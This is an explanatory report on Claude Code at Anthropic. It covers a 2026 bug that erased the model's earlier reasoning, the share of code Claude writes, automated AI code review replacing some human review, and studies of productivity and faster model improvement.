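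The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn after that, so Claude continued working but increasingly forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and staff's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug.

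Part of the reason was that Anthropic's own setup differed from its customers'. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking hid the bug in most terminal sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Staff took more than a week to find the cause, and Anthropic released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits sooner than expected. Employees had free, unlimited use in 2025, and if they still did, they would have had little reason to notice that.

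On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evals, saw a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on 20 April. A loss that small is very hard to notice in daily work, so more antfooding would probably not have caught it.

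In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic began investigating them in early March, but at first found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. When a feedback channel always contains complaints, it is easy to spot a broken button but much harder to tell that the model has become slightly less capable for some people.

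Anthropic said it could make the fixes because users had reported problems through the /feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. It promised broader evals for every change to the system prompt and more gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. It also said more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets. Those employees will be more likely to run into customers' problems, but they will no longer test upcoming features before release, which the team also needs.

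## How much of the code Claude writes, who checks it and what is gained

In May 2025 a host of Latent Space asked how much of its own code Claude Code had written. The first answer was about 80%. Wu thought that made sense but added that people reviewed a lot of the code, and Cherny then put it at "maybe like 80, 90%". Claude usually wrote the first version, and an engineer stepped in if it wasn't good. Cherny did some jobs himself, such as intricate changes to how the program organises its data, because he had strong opinions about them and found doing the work easier than explaining it.

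That estimate covered one product, built by the people most enthusiastic about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made claims about the whole company. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September he put Anthropic's share at "70, 80, 90%". About a month later he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded that it held on many teams but not uniformly.

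*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged that autumn, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. Redwood thought the share would be closer to 90% if it also included scripts that people run once and throw away.

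According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's first release. The 90% that Anthropic's leaders quoted in public also included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because it can't trace every line Claude writes and some of the remaining lines come from other software, not from people. O'Reilly, introducing Wu's 2026 talk with Addy Osmani, gave 90% for "Anthropic's code" without defining it, and presumably meant the broader count. WorkOS, a software company, put the share at over 90% for the Claude Code team alone.

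In July 2026 Wu told Willison that Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for team chat, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. This figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and leaves out whatever engineers wrote with Claude Code. Wu said engineers still preferred Claude Code for their most complex tasks, so the other 35% probably included much of the harder work, and Claude may have written most of that too.

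### Lines, pull requests and effort

Suppose an engineer merges ten pull requests in a 40-hour week. Claude writes six of them: five 20-line bug fixes and a 1,700-line set of tests. The engineer writes the other four, which total 200 lines but include a difficult change to how the program stores its data. The engineer spends 30 hours on those four and 10 hours instructing Claude and checking its work.

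Claude has written 1,800 of the 2,000 lines, or 90%, and six of the ten pull requests, or 60%, but those six took up only a quarter of the engineer's week. If they would have taken the engineer 20 hours by hand, the engineer has done 50 hours of work in 40, a gain of 25%.

Redwood Research guessed that engineers would work less than twice as fast when AI writes 90% of the code. They would work ten times as fast only if the remaining 10% were all they had left to do. AI also makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises Claude's share much faster than it raises useful output. Staff who use Claude as much as possible to test it raise the share further.

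### Who reviews the changes

When Latent Space asked in May 2025 how companies should manage all this new code, Wu said whoever merged it was responsible for it and had to make sure it was well maintained, well documented and sensibly structured, even if Claude had written most of it. Cherny said a human still reviewed changes at Anthropic, and that this mattered for the safety of the models.

Claude was already doing some of the checking. On the Claude Code project, it ran automatically on proposed changes, looking for spelling mistakes, comments that no longer matched the code, and violations of house rules that conventional software couldn't easily detect. It added its corrections to the pull request. Cherny said it had also become easier to insist on tests. He used to feel "like a jerk" for asking a colleague to write them, but now Claude could write them.

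By October 2025, Claude reviewed every pull request first and a human approved the merge. False alarms were a problem. The publication Every reported that Cherny's review command started several subagents to look for faults, then five more to challenge their findings.

In 2026 Wu told Osmani that five to ten agents examined a change at the same time. Each had a slightly different task, and the system removed duplicate findings. Her team had plotted the number of agents against recall, the share of real bugs that the review finds, and chosen one of the most thorough settings because the added cost was modest. The agents also read code outside the proposed change. When an engineer was reorganising encryption code for a file system, the agents found a bug in neighbouring code that would have undone the work.

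Human reviewers therefore had less to do. For most pull requests, they skimmed for obvious problems and poor design and assumed that the code worked. The author became responsible for the change from start to finish, including any bugs that appeared after release. Wu explained that junior engineers could otherwise produce large numbers of barely tested pull requests and leave senior colleagues to sort them out.

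Anthropic still expected engineers to understand every line an agent wrote for them, so they could spot security holes and respond quickly when something failed. That is hard to do when each engineer produces several times as much code as before. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that human review had become a bottleneck.

By July the company had removed people from some reviews altogether. Wu told Willison that changes to the core of Claude Code always went to a code owner, an engineer who must approve any change to a particular area, such as Claude's system prompt. In the product's outer layers, Claude increasingly did the whole review. The team had taken more than six months to reach this point, and had stopped human review only for files where the automated reviewer seemed to be catching every problem.

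### How past incidents test the reviewer

After a bug reaches customers, the team finds the pull request that caused it and works out how to make the automated reviewer catch that kind of bug. The team also adds the pull request to an eval set, and reruns the whole set before changing the reviewer or giving it a new model. A new version that misses an old bug fails, even if it does better elsewhere.

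Testing a code reviewer on past incidents is a sound but limited method. The incidents are real mistakes that got past the checks in place at the time, but they include only mistakes that somebody has already traced. A reviewer can catch every one and still miss a new kind of fault, and you can't tell from incidents alone how often it raises false alarms on good code.

Wu's statement that Claude was catching 100% of the issues in certain files raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic could establish that only by comparing Claude's findings with problems found by people or revealed by incidents. Once people stop reading changes to those files, only incidents are left for comparison. Having a person check a random sample of the changes would keep some of the lost evidence, though Wu did not mention doing so.

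Anthropic has reported that its automated reviewer, when applied to past changes, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That would have been a substantial improvement, since all of those bugs had reached customers. But automated review missed the spring 2026 bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, as did the people who reviewed that change.

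### The two things Wu wanted to measure

In May 2025 Cherny told Latent Space that counting lines of code "isn't terrible" as a measure of productivity, mainly because a better one is so hard to find. Wu named two others that the team was trying to pin down, one of which was cycle time, for instance the time between the first commit (the first saved set of changes) and the merge. She called it "very tricky to get right".

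Cycle time, measured from first commit to merge, can fall without features arriving sooner. An engineer who used to commit a rough version on Monday and merge on Thursday had a cycle time of three days. If the engineer now works with Claude from Monday to Wednesday before committing anything, and still merges on Thursday, cycle time falls to one day. Light human review also shortens cycle time, whether or not the code is good.

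Wu's other measure was the number of features that nobody would have built without Claude Code. As an example, she said that customer support staff would report a bug in an app, and sometimes an engineer would answer ten minutes later that Claude Code had made a fix. When colleagues praised these engineers, the engineers said they probably wouldn't have fixed the bug without Claude Code. The work would have taken them too far from what they were doing, and the bug would have gone into a long backlog.

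This comes closer to what a customer would notice, but it depends on a guess about what people would have done without the tool. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) asked its staff to guess, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples included dashboards, documentation and small repairs that made daily work less irritating. This work has some value, but people had been leaving it undone because they thought other work mattered more.

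A neglected job occasionally turns out to be important. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

### Output per engineer

Cherny told Dan Shipper in October 2025 that Anthropic had roughly doubled in size since January, while productivity per engineer, measured mainly in pull requests, had risen by almost 70%. If the number of engineers also doubled, they were merging about 3.4 times as many pull requests in total (2 × 1.7). New hires usually lower the average while they learn, so the gain is more impressive than it would be for a stable team. Anthropic's December study found that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% after the engineering department adopted Claude Code.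 The two figures probably come from the same measurement.

In 2026 Wu told Osmani that engineers were producing about 200% more code than a year earlier, or three times as much. WorkOS reported the same percentage increase in merges per engineer per day since Anthropic adopted the tool, which is a different quantity over a different period. Both may have tripled, or one account may have confused the two. According to Anthropic's June report, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

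Neither lines nor pull requests measure the value of the work. An engineer can split one change into five pull requests, and introducing a bug and then fixing it counts as two. Long-winded code raises the line count, and Cherny told Shipper that his favourite changes were the ones that deleted code. In the example of the ten pull requests, if the engineer would have skipped the tests without Claude, the week's output rises from 300 lines to 2,000 but the company gains only one set of tests.

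Even so, an eightfold increase is hard to dismiss entirely. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that if each new line were as good and as concise as the old ones, a researcher's total output would more than double under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed.

Redwood's guess of less than double was for late 2025, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other, but they rest on opposite views of the extra code. Anthropic's staff offer some support for both views. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. That removes part of Redwood's objection, though good code can still be of little use.

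### What people report and what trials find

Anthropic's December study drew on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviews with 53 of them, and records of Claude Code use. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

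Individual results varied a good deal around the averages. About one respondent in seven reported a gain of more than 100%, while others spent longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up or understand its code. Anthropic recruited respondents through internal channels and by approaching them directly, which may have attracted enthusiasts, and all of them were judging their own company's product.

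People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR reported a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

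That trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools from early 2025. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no gain. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

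Anthropic noted that its staff avoided using Claude in conditions similar to those in which AI had slowed METR's developers, such as work on large codebases the developers already knew well. Some of the gains Anthropic's employees saw may therefore come from knowing when not to use the tool. Because they choose which tasks to delegate, the gains on those tasks are also a poor guide to the whole job. In January 2026 seven METR employees produced 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, and METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR's researcher treated them as a rough upper limit and believed the true increase in productivity was substantially lower.

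Anthropic's researchers reported much larger gains in a March 2026 poll. The median respondent, out of 130, reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's work on overestimates. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The March poll was larger, but it also relied on people's impressions.

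### Whether the models improve faster

A more demanding test for a company that builds AI is whether its models get better sooner. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

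The estimate is uncertain. The main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, put the pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gave the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

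Still, this is the best evidence that the gains at Anthropic go beyond writing more code. Engineers were merging eight times as much code and researchers thought they were producing four times as much, while the models were improving about twice as fast. Those figures have different baselines, but one would expect roughly this pattern, since training a better model also takes computing power, time for experiments and good decisions about what to try.
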